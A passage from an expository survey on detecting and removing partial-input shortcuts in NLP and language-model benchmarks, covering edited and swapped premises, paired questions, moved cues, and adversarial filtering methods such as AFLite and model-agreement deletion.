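| weakener | strengthener | 76 |
| strengthener | weakener | 75 |

After the edit, a hypothesis-only model would be wrong on every item it had previously got right. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the SNLI items, so it used the premise in most cases.

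Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% on SNLI neutral items that became entailments. Each SNLI row has 50 items, so the standard error of that figure is about 7 points. The true rate is very likely below 70%, and the result is not clearly better than the 33% expected from guessing.

RoBERTa may have learned to treat an added purpose or detail as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirms it. Or the new premises may have made the hypotheses likely without making them certain. The accuracies alone don't show which explanation is right, but counting how often RoBERTa kept answering "neutral" would help.

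Disputed labels probably account for some of the errors. In one item, the edited premise has a girl enjoying food at her favourite restaurant, and the hypothesis is that she debates eating at a certain restaurant. The new label is contradiction, although she could be debating where to eat next. The kappa between the two authors' labels was 0.78 on the SNLI items. If the three labels were equally common, the two authors agreed on about 85% of items, so even a very good model might not score much higher than that.

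### Swapping in a random premise

Editing premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea. Their Counterfactual Attentiveness Test replaces the premise with one from a randomly chosen item. The new pair is almost always unrelated, so its correct label is neutral. The score is

attentiveness = the share of non-neutral predictions that change after the swap.

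A full-input model that relied only on the hypothesis would score 0%. Unlike deleting the premise, the swap keeps the input in the format the model was trained on.

They exclude items that the model originally called neutral because "neutral" is also the right answer after the swap, so a model that keeps this answer may have used both premises or ignored both. The exclusion is necessary, but it prevents the test from detecting reliance on cues for the neutral label, and Srikanth and Rudinger's model may have had the most trouble with that label.

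Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 random pairs from each dataset to check that the two sentences in each pair were unrelated. At least 92% of pairs were unrelated in every dataset they kept. They dropped SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70% of its random pairs. SNLI's annotators assumed where possible that both sentences were about the same person, so a premise about a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard contradicts a hypothesis about a person walking on rough terrain.

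The next table gives the range of scores for up to 12 trained models and the largest lead of a partial-input model over the majority baseline. RTE and WANLI are NLI datasets. QQP and PAWS ask whether two texts are paraphrases, and SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that its passages don't answer.

| Dataset | Partial-input lead (points) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 10.5 | 97–100 |
| WANLI | 7.4 | 98–100 |
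| MultiNLI | 26.3 | 47–82 |
| QQP | 15.6 | 97–100 |
| PAWS | 2.8 | 79–100 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 65.1 | 98–100 |

On MultiNLI, between 18% and 53% of non-neutral predictions stayed the same after the premise changed. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost always changed their answers, even though that dataset's partial-input baseline was much stronger. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high partial-input score poorly predicts how full-input models behave.

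The 47% attentiveness on MultiNLI came from a small T5 model that had barely learned the task. It scored 61% on whole items, compared with 56% for the same model trained on hypotheses alone. The other models' attentiveness ranged from 64% to 82%.

A prediction can also stay unchanged for reasons other than a cue. On PAWS, one RoBERTa model kept 21% of its relevant predictions after the swap, although the same architecture trained on one sentence did no better than the majority baseline. PAWS pairs share nearly all their words, so the model was never trained on unrelated pairs and may not have learned how to classify them. The same could happen on MultiNLI, because its writers composed every hypothesis for a particular premise. When Elazar and colleagues added random pairs to a larger T5 model's MultiNLI training data, its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% while its ordinary accuracy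 stayed at 89.3%. Either the cues had contributed almost nothing to its accuracy, or the model had mainly learned to recognise unrelated pairs.

A high score can also be misleading, because a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would do very well on random pairs, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises are a harder test because they stay close to the hypothesis.

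In visual question answering, two models changed about 64% of the relevant answers when the image changed and 89% when the question changed. By the definition Elazar and colleagues use, these figures mean that the models attend more to text than to images, although they say the opposite. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from questions whose answer was "no" for both images. This was true of 4 of the 25 image swaps checked by hand, so a perfect model might score only about 84% when the image changes.

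The most surprising result is that GPT-3 became less attentive on MultiNLI when given worked examples. Without examples, its accuracy was 53.7% and its attentiveness 92.9%. With nine examples, three for each label, accuracy rose to 77.4% and attentiveness fell to 62.0%. On RTE, it remained almost perfectly attentive. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had memorised the test items, but that doesn't explain why examples made such a difference. The examples may also have changed which predictions counted towards attentiveness. If, without examples, GPT-3 answered "neutral" whenever it was unsure, only its clearest cases would have counted towards the 92.9%.

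These results qualify Srikanth and Rudinger's 2022 conclusion that models trained on data with artifacts were not overgeneralising from them. Their study tested one model on SNLI and its defeasible extension, while Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on the shortcut depends on the dataset and the model. The two studies' conclusions differ more than their measurements, though. RoBERTa models of the same size scored 73% on the edited SNLI items and 73% for attentiveness on MultiNLI. Srikanth and Rudinger emphasised the answers that changed correctly, while Elazar and colleagues emphasised those that failed to change.

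### Different questions with the same options

In multiple-choice benchmarks, the equivalent of changing the premise is changing the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, found pairs of existing questions that could share the same two options but had different answers. One pair has the options "the sun" and "the rain". A model that relies only on the options gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets exactly one right.

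Balepur and Rudinger searched 7,611 questions from six commonsense and science datasets. They treated each question as a point in a graph and connected two questions if the gold answer of each was close in meaning to a distractor of the other, as the gold answer "rain" is to the distractor "rainfall". This condition helps keep the options plausible. They then computed a maximum matching, the largest set of connections in which no question appears twice. It contained 410 pairs, or 820 questions.

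They ranked 12 language models by accuracy on the original questions and again on the paired ones, showing the question and options each time. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's tau. If C pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in the opposite order, then

τ = (C − D)/(C + D).

Tau was 0.88 when prompts included five worked examples and 0.91 when they included ten. The 12 models form 66 pairs, so four pairs were reversed with five examples and three with ten. None of the models seems to owe its rank mainly to ignoring the questions.

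Stable rankings don't show that the original scores are free of inflation, because every model may benefit from the same shortcuts. Suppose three models know the answers to 50%, 60% and 70% of a set of four-option questions. Without shortcuts, they guess the rest with 25% accuracy. Shortcuts raise that to 45%, but don't help on the two-option paired questions, where guessing scores 50%:

| Model | Original, without shortcuts (%) | Original, with shortcuts (%) | Paired questions (%) |
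|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5 | 72.5 | 75 |
| B | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| C | 77.5 | 83.5 | 85 |

The order never changes, so tau is 1, but shortcuts add 6 to 10 points to the original scores and reduce the gap between A and C from 15 points to 11.

Balepur and Rudinger found that models with higher full-input scores also tended to have higher choices-only scores. Stronger models could therefore rely more on the shortcut without any change in the ranking. They warn against subtracting the choices-only score to correct for this, because a model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is given. A later position paper, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), describes the result as showing that none of the models used such shortcuts "to rank highly". Rankings can't support a stronger claim than that, but in their original abstract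 Balepur and Rudinger say that the models show no reliance on choices-only shortcuts when they see the question. Chandak and colleagues cite the study for the weaker point that a model need not exploit such shortcuts.

A model's accuracy on the paired questions shows more about how much it relies on the shortcut than its rank does. Each time a model ignores the questions in a pair, it gets one of them wrong, so a model with accuracy a can have ignored them in at most a fraction 2(1 − a) of the pairs. For a model with 90% accuracy, that is at most 20% of pairs.

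### Similar tests on newer models

*ArchitectureIQ* (2026) applied the same design to current models. Its questions describe a dataset and three ways of training a neural network on it, and the model has to predict which will work best. The questions come in pairs that offer the same three options but describe datasets with different winners. A model that ignores the dataset can score at most 50%, while random guessing scores 33%.

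| Model | Accuracy (%) | Pairs with a changed answer (%) | Correct answers repeated after the flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 23 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 6 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50 | 10 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | 6 | 97 |

GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer in only three of the 52 pairs. These models based their answers almost entirely on the candidates, but they didn't necessarily use a flaw in the questions. If a model can't predict how the dataset affects training, choosing a generally sound candidate is a reasonable fallback. The researchers also kept only pairs in which the winner changed, so even a usually reliable default has to fail once in each pair.

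*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reversed the conditions in maintenance questions so that the recommended repair no longer followed, and added "None of the above" as the correct option. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63% of the time and chose "None of the above" 21% of the time. Two Mistral models chose the old answer about half the time. However, models may avoid "None of the above" for reasons unrelated to the reversed conditions. A useful control would be to keep the original conditions, delete the correct repair and measure how often the models choose "None of the above".

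In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 40 medical questions with images and replaced each image with one that made a distractor correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers attribute this to learned associations between images and answers, though they accept that the new images may also have been harder to interpret. A model that ignored the images would keep its old answers and score close to zero after the swap. GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time, so it was using the images. We would need to know how many of its errors repeated the old answer to estimate how often it relied on something else.

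Gu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 175 questions that clinicians judged unanswerable without the image. Without it, GPT-5 scored 37.7%, where chance is 20%. When the researchers replaced all the distractors with irrelevant ones, its score fell to 20%, so it had been getting useful information from the original distractors. With the image, the same replacement raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%. Irrelevant distractors are easier to reject, so this doesn't rule out some reliance on cues in the original distractors, but GPT-5 evidently didn't need those cues when it had the image.

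*To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) took another approach and removed the options altogether from a benchmark about what people believe other people believe. Reasoning models improved, although they could no longer guess from a list. Their traces suggest that they had been searching for ways to justify particular options. Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The paper attributes this fall to dependence on the options, but losing the chance to guess could also account for a fall of that size.

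### Moving a cue without changing the answer

Most of the edits described so far change the correct answer. A model that then gives a wrong answer may be relying on a cue, or it may be unable to solve the new item. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) avoids this problem by moving a cue without changing the correct answer.

One study tested language models as judges, which read the log of an AI agent's failed task and identify the step that caused the failure. In 311 of these logs, the benchmark's builders had inserted an error into the run of an agent that normally recorded its reasoning at each step. As a side effect, the steps after the error contained no reasoning. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore identified the error in 99.7% of the logs, even though this rule ignores what the text means.

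To test whether judges used this cue, Xu and Gao filled the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning about the task. This extended the reasoning to the final step without moving the error.

| Judge | Original accuracy (%) | Points lost after the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 99.7–100 | 31–36 |
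| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on the benchmark | 99.7–100 | 98–99 |

The added text could have confused the judges for reasons unrelated to the cue. To estimate this effect, Xu and Gao gave the same logs to Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning and to a classifier that reads each step separately and can't see where the reasoning stops. Qwen3-8B lost 4.5 points and the classifier lost 9.0. The fine-tuned judges' loss beyond this is strong evidence that they relied on the cue. The prompted judges lost no more than the classifier, so they show little sign of using the cue, even though the same logs contained it.

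Xu and Gao also measured how often a judge's answer followed the cue to its new position. The fine-tuned judges' answers did this in at most 8.4% of cases, so on this measure alone these judges would have looked almost as sound as the prompted ones. Their answers mostly moved to some other step after the error. A model can therefore depend on a cue without using a rule as simple as "choose the last step with reasoning", so researchers need to measure the loss of accuracy as well as where the answers move.

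The contrast between prompted and fine-tuned judges is relevant to older NLI results. Like the fine-tuned judges, the models that Gururangan and colleagues tested and those that kept their answers on MultiNLI had all trained on data with the same cues as the test. But Xu and Gao's comparison covers a single agent system with an unusually strong cue, so it may not carry over to the many weak cues in SNLI.

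### What each design can detect

| Design | What the researcher changes | What it can detect | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard subsets | nothing | a gap in accuracy | reliance and differences in difficulty |
| Edited premise | the premise and the correct label | answers that ignore a relevant change | reliance and failure at the new inference |
| Random premise | the premise, which becomes unrelated | non-neutral answers that no longer have support | cues for "neutral", and models that only compare words |
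| Paired questions | the question and the correct option | answers based on the options alone | inflation shared by all models, if only ranks are compared |
| Moved cue | the cue | dependence on that cue | every cue that the researcher didn't move |

If an edit changes the correct option and the model changes its answer to match, the model must have used the edited part of the item. Before attributing a wrong answer to the shortcut, the researcher has to show that the model could have solved the edited item, for example by giving that item to a comparable model that never learned the cue.

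Accuracy on hard items should also be considered alongside errors on easy ones. In another set of 168 logs, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that always blames the final step. GPT-4.1 did worse than the rule overall. It found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed, but it missed 39 errors that the rule found. The first result alone would look like good evidence of careful reading.

Moving a cue from the correct option to a wrong one gives the clearest evidence of whether a model relies on it, but the researcher has to know which cue to move. This method would suit the familiar cues in multiple-choice tests, such as the length of the options. In the item about the boiling point of water, the correct option was "100 °C at sea-level pressure". A researcher could shorten it to "100 °C" and change the distractor "110 °C" to "110 °C at sea-level pressure". The correct answer would still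 be 100 °C, but a model that relied on length would now choose 110 °C.

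## Removing the items that a partial-input model solves

When a partial-input model answers too many items correctly, the makers of a benchmark can delete those items or replace their distractors. In adversarial filtering, they repeat this with a chosen model until it does badly. This process is certain to lower that model's score, so the lower score is weak evidence that the remaining items are sound.

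### Replacing distractors: SWAG and HellaSwag

*SWAG* introduced the method in 2018. Each SWAG question gives a video caption and the start of the next one, with four possible endings. The correct ending comes from the real caption. For the distractors, a language model wrote 1,023 endings for each context, and an algorithm selected the most deceptive:

1. Start with nine machine-written endings for each context.
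2. Split the contexts at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
3. Train a classifier on the training part to distinguish real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In each test context, find the endings that the classifier rates below the real one. Swap two of them for endings from the pool that it rates higher.
5. Repeat with a new split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

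The classifier combined four small models that relied mainly on stylistic features, such as length, word choice and the order of common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the surviving endings to catch any that fitted the context as well as the real one. People answered 88% of the final questions correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

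BERT soon scored 86.7%. Zellers and colleagues found that it needed only 64 training examples to pass the previous best score of 59%. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. When they also removed the context, BERT still scored 60.4%, so it could identify most of the real endings from their vocabulary alone.

A stronger filter alone would not have prevented this. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below roughly 75%. The algorithm can only choose from the endings in the pool, and too few could pass for human writing. With endings from GPT, a better language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

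HellaSwag therefore combined the better text generator with BERT as the filter, and added longer passages from how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% on the result, and people scored 95.6%. Models not used in the filtering also did badly, which suggested that the new distractors were hard for models in general, although all of these models were weaker than BERT. A choices-only classifier built on a 2025 model later scored 87%, so the filtering no longer protected HellaSwag against newer models, much as had happened with SWAG.

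Zellers and colleagues also report that BERT scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag after training on SWAG, and take this as a sign that it had learned SWAG's quirks. A low score was likely anyway, because they had chosen distractors that BERT misclassified. A fairer comparison is with BERT trained on HellaSwag, which scored 46.7% on the same questions, and the 12-point gap still supports their view.

### Deleting items: AFLite

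SWAG's method needs a large supply of spare distractors. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) deletes whole items instead, so it works on datasets that people wrote. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues developed it in *WINOGRANDE* (2019) for sentences with an ambiguous reference. In one, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones "because he was very weak", and the model has to decide who "he" is. A twin sentence replaces "weak" with "strong", which changes the answer to Jason.

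Sakaguchi and colleagues began with about 53,000 such items and proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the items, then discard those items.
2. Use this model once to convert each of the other 47,000 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Draw m = 10,000 items at random and train a linear classifier to predict the answer from the embedding. Record its predictions for all the items it did not train on. Do this n = 64 times.
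4. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the k = 500 items with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least τ = 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on what is left. Stop when fewer than 500 items reach the threshold or fewer than 10,000 remain.

A linear classifier only multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds the results, so training 64 of them takes far less computing than retraining a language model in every round.

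In the first round, a classifier leaves out 37,000 of the 47,000 items. Each item therefore receives about 64 × 37/47, or 50, held-out predictions. The table follows three items through this round, with invented counts:

| Item | Held-out predictions | Correct | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William and Jason climb walls | 50 | 47 | 0.94 | deleted, if among the top 500 |
| An item with a weaker cue | 49 | 38 | 0.78 | above 0.75 but outside the top 500, so kept for now |
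| Robert gets up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so he has less time before school | 52 | 28 | 0.54 | kept |

The next round trains new classifiers without the 500 deleted items. If those items were the main source of the weaker cue, the second item's score might fall to 0.70, low enough for the item to be kept. Deleting in small batches avoids removing such items unnecessarily. The scores become less reliable as the dataset shrinks, because each item receives fewer held-out predictions. With 12,282 items left, each receives only about 12.

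AFLite deleted the climbing item and kept the one about getting up. After more than 60 rounds, 12,282 items remained. Sakaguchi and colleagues saw a pattern of sentiment in many of the deleted items. In the climbing item, being limited to beginner walls sounds negative, and so does "weak". AFLite made the embeddings of the two answer groups overlap almost completely, while deleting items according to the pointwise mutual information between their words and the answers left the groups clearly separated.

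One drawback was that about a third of the remaining questions no longer had their twins. Twins, like Balepur and Rudinger's paired questions, can reveal that a model ignores the part that differs between them, which a single question can't do.

### What AFLite did to SNLI

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) first tested AFLite on artificial data with a planted cue. The data were points in two concentric rings, which a linear classifier can't separate, and 75% of the points had extra features that revealed which ring they were in. On the version with the widest gap between the rings, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%. A non-linear classifier's accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%, because it could learn the rings themselves.

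They then filtered SNLI with embeddings from three models of different strength. In each case they trained new models on the filtered data and tested them on filtered items (accuracy in per cent):

| Tested | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
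| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Far stronger models have since replaced all of those in the table, but the pattern is still useful. RoBERTa scored 78.9% after filtering with the weakest model and 62.6% after filtering with RoBERTa itself. The smaller training set can't explain the drop, because RoBERTa scored 88.3% when trained on a random subset of the same size.

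The hypothesis-only score of 48.5% is hard to interpret because, as Le Bras and colleagues mention, the filtered data contain many more neutral items than contradictions. The majority baseline must therefore be above one third, and part of the 48.5% may come from the new imbalance.

Human accuracy also fell by 10 points, which suggests that some deleted items were simply easy. The artificial data could not reveal this problem because a linear classifier could not do the real task there. On SNLI, AFLite's classifiers used embeddings of the whole item, which RoBERTa's own output layer also uses to predict the label. If RoBERTa correctly infers that a smiling man in a green apron is a smiling man, a linear classifier can probably extract that answer from the embeddings too. AFLite can therefore detect cues that exist only when both sentences are present, which a hypothesis-only filter would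 miss, but it cannot distinguish these cues from simple inferences.

To find out whether filtering produced better training data, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 filtered SNLI items, on a random 182,000 and on all 550,000. They tested it on other datasets without further training (accuracy in per cent):

| Test | All items | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
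| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| NLI Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

HANS consists of pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words or phrases from the premise, so a model that relies on overlap does badly. Filtering produced large gains on HANS, although results varied a great deal between training runs. Le Bras and colleagues used only the HANS pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise. A model that had only become more reluctant to predict entailment would also have improved on these pairs, and its accuracy on the entailed pairs would show whether this happened. On the other tests, the filtered subset did about as well as the full data with a third of the items. Further training on *Adversarial NLI* gave gains of 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points on its three rounds. Filtering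 evidently removed something that had hindered RoBERTa on certain tests, but it did not make RoBERTa better at inference in general.

### Agreement among language models

Many recent benchmarks are too small for AFLite, which needs thousands of items to train its classifiers. Their makers can instead prompt several language models with part of each item and delete the items that the models agree on.

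In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed the questions that a partial-input model could solve from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions on biology that serves as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They wanted to know whether language models remain ignorant of such material if developers remove it from their training text. A model that could guess the answers would appear to know the material even if it didn't, and always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original set.

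Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% on WMDP-Bio when shown only the answer options. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.8% of the benchmark. Removing these left 868 questions, called WMDP-Bio Robust.

Three independent guessers would all be right on (1/4)³ of the questions, which is 1.6%, or about 20. That comparison shows that the models were not guessing, but their individual scores had shown this already. If the three models had kept their actual scores and succeeded on unrelated questions, they would all have been right on

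0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 ≈ 14.1%

of them, or about 179. The real figure is more than twice as high, so the successes were concentrated on certain questions. This makes deletion a reasonable idea.

### Why the filter models can't test the result

The three models were right on every deleted question, so their scores on the remainder follow from subtraction. If a model scored a on the whole set, and a share f was deleted, its new score is

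(a − f)/(1 − f).

For WMDP-Bio this gives:

| Filter model | Correct out of 1,273 | Correct out of the remaining 868 | New score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 696 | 291 | 33.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 654 | 249 | 28.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 638 | 233 | 26.8 |

OLMo's score falls from 50.1% to about 27%, which looks like guessing. But this number can be obtained without running OLMo again, and it would be the same whatever cues the 868 questions contain.

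Suppose, as an extreme case, that all questions are equally guessable and that any model of a certain ability has an independent 50% chance of answering each one correctly. Three such models will agree on the right answer for 12.5% of the questions. Deleting these questions lowers each of the three models' scores to (50 − 12.5)/87.5, or about 43%. A fourth model of the same ability still scores 50%, because the deleted questions were no easier for it than the rest. Distinguishing this case from a successful filter therefore requires testing a model that was not used in the filtering.

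After a filter removes the questions one model can answer from the options alone, another model can still score far above chance on the rest. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried each question eight times, seeing only the options, in random order. Ovcharov deleted the questions Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128. With only the options of these remaining questions, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance, and GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, scored 51.5%.

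Ovcharov checked that a preference for certain answer positions did not produce this result. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the remaining questions, but it answered "A" 92% of the time, and A was often correct. With each model's position preference subtracted, GPT-5.6 was still 26.5 points above chance and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 points, while most of the 18 outside models were within about 3 points of chance. The filtered set was therefore nearly free of shortcuts for most models but not for the strongest, whose scores people are likely to care about most.

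The questions that the filter rejected were guessable for other models too, with 11 of 12 models scoring between 51.8% and 78.9% on them. The filter missed questions that only a more capable model could answer from the options, and a stronger filter would presumably miss questions that still more capable models could answer that way.

### Different agreement rules

Two other filters from 2026 withhold a different part of the item from the model. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) filtered QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, by dropping every question that at least two of three models answered correctly without the passage. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that assist scientists, dropped multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answered correctly, to reduce the risk that systems would answer from their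 training.

The rules differ in how many sound items they delete by luck. For four-option items and independent guesses, the shares are:

| Rule | Example | Deleted by luck (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all of three models right | O'Brien and colleagues | 1.6 |
| one model right at least 5 times out of 8 | Ovcharov | 2.7 |
| both of two models right | *HeurekaBench* | 6.3 |
| at least two of three models right | Eltahir and colleagues | 15.6 |

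Losing random items does little harm beyond shrinking the benchmark, whereas a strict removal rule such as unanimity keeps questions that two of the three models can answer. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether the benchmark's makers can spare the items. Eltahir and colleagues did not filter RACE, another reading benchmark, because too few questions per passage would have remained.

They also excluded their three filter models when they measured how much the remaining QuALITY questions depend on the passage, so the result comes only from models that the filter did not select against. Without the passage, the other eight models lost an average of 56% of their accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy would fall to about 35%, while guessing scores 25%. On unfiltered RACE, the average loss was 43%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the filter.

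### How filtering changed the conclusions about WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues had trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, which they call the strong filter. The weak filter was the same except in the final stage of training, where a classifier allowed some of the listed documents back in. The models then answered the WMDP-Bio questions in full, and a lower score was the aim (accuracy in per cent):

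| Training text | All 1,273 questions | The 405 deleted questions | The 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The main conclusion still holds, since both text filters lower the score on every set. The score drops by about 9 points on the 868 questions, compared with 12 or 13 on the full set. As a share of the score above chance, however, the drop is larger on the 868 questions, at about half compared with 42% to 46% on the full set.

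Removing the questions that other models could guess does change the order of the two text filters. The strong filter looks better on the full benchmark, and the weak one looks slightly better on the remaining questions. The weak filter's lead is seven questions out of 868, too few to prefer it. But the strong filter's advantage on the full benchmark comes entirely from the removed questions, so it is poor evidence that the strong filter removes more knowledge.

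The middle column also casts doubt on the label "shortcut", which O'Brien and colleagues give to the 405 questions. Removing biology from the training text reduced accuracy on these questions by 17 to 24 points, about twice as much as on the others. If models had answered them only through cues such as length, losing biological knowledge should have made little difference. Many of these questions probably test biology, and a model that knows the subject can recognise the true statement among the options. Deleting them makes the benchmark harder to guess, but also removes the questions on which the intervention had the largest effect.

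### New cues and lost inferences

Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting SNLI's easy items in 2018 and decided against it. Their first objection was that deletion can create a new artifact. The word "no" is associated with contradiction. Suppose it occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 840 are contradictions, 80 are neutral and 80 are entailments. If a filter deletes all the contradictions, "no" becomes a perfect sign that the label is *not* contradiction. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the old data would do badly on the remaining items, but one trained on the remaining items would learn the reversed cue. Keeping 80 of the 840 contradictions would balance the word, which is closer to the remedy they recommended.

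AFLite partly answers this objection because it trains new classifiers in every round. When contradictions with "no" become scarce, the classifiers learn the reversed cue, and the items that follow it can then be deleted. Le Bras and colleagues compared this with deleting the same number of items in a single pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the single-pass data and 62.6% on the repeatedly filtered data. Filters that use prompted models lack this safeguard because the models don't learn from the items that remain. Someone has to train a classifier on those items afterwards to find out whether deletion has introduced a cue.

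The other objection was that easy items contain real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". The examples in Le Bras and colleagues' paper support this objection. AFLite deleted a pair in which a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." It kept a pair in which an older gentleman speaks at a podium and the hypothesis is that a man is giving a speech. That pair is labeled neutral, although many readers would choose entailment.

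*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that this pattern was general. Five crowd workers had labelled each test item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stronger the filter model, the less the workers had agreed on the items that remained. Low agreement can mean that an item is hard, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Phang and colleagues argue that such items can still be valuable if a model has to predict how people's answers divide. But scoring them against a single majority label makes comparisons between models depend on the most disputed cases.

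### Sets tuned to one family of models

Phang and colleagues applied a version of AFLite to the test items of four datasets, using each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the filter. They then ranked the same 18 models on each filtered set. The rankings varied greatly with the filter, especially on SNLI and MultiNLI. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places. No model gained rank in this way, and all lost rank except the weakest, which could fall no further.

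Part of the instability is due to chance, an explanation Phang and colleagues also give. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test set, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model. If 1,500 items remain and a model's true accuracy is 40%, the standard error of its score is about 1.3 points. With 18 models within 10 points of each other, chance will often change their order. But chance would not make a model consistently fall on the set filtered with a related model, so that result is better evidence of unfairness.

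Phang and colleagues suggest a mixed group of filter models as a possible remedy, since it should spread this disadvantage more evenly. They point out that it takes more resources and would not solve the problem of disputed labels, which occurred with every filter. They don't reject adversarial filtering, but they advise testing a wide range of models and not using the filter models themselves to measure the new set's difficulty.

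In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found that deleting the items flagged as shortcuts changed the ranking of models no more than deleting random items did, while deleting badly written items changed it more. A benchmark used only to rank models may therefore gain little from a shortcut filter. AFLite probably changes rankings much more than the *BenchMarker* filter does because it removes almost all easy items, not just a narrow class of them.

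### Deleting what knowledge can solve

A filter based on choices-only success removes items regardless of how the model solved them. On TruthfulQA, for example, it would delete about five sixths of the items, although *BenchMarker* counted only 6% as shortcuts.

One question in the Ukrainian exam asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor changes "minor" to "various". Someone who knows the civil code can reject that distractor without reading the question, because the law contains no such rule. GPT-5.6 may have answered many of the remaining questions this way, since Ovcharov's tests found no sign that it had memorised the published exam. Whether to remove these questions depends on what the exam is for.

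A benchmark's makers can reply that a sound item can still be unsuitable for a particular purpose. O'Brien and colleagues needed to detect small amounts of remaining knowledge, and questions that a model can answer by elimination make that harder. They kept the full benchmark alongside the reduced one, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on removing those questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues likewise released 31,000 of the items that AFLite had deleted, as extra training data.

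### A defensible procedure

The safest use of a filter is to flag items for review and to report results with and without them. In practice, that could mean the following:

1. State what the benchmark should measure, and decide in advance whether recognising a true option or inferring the question counts as part of it.
2. Choose filter models from several developers. Set aside at least one other model, as capable as the strongest system the benchmark will test, and don't use it for filtering.
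3. Run each filter model several times with the options in random order, and calculate how many items the chosen rule would delete by luck.
4. Have people who know the subject read the flagged items. They should separate items with a cue in the wording from those that take relevant knowledge, and correct any wrong labels they find.
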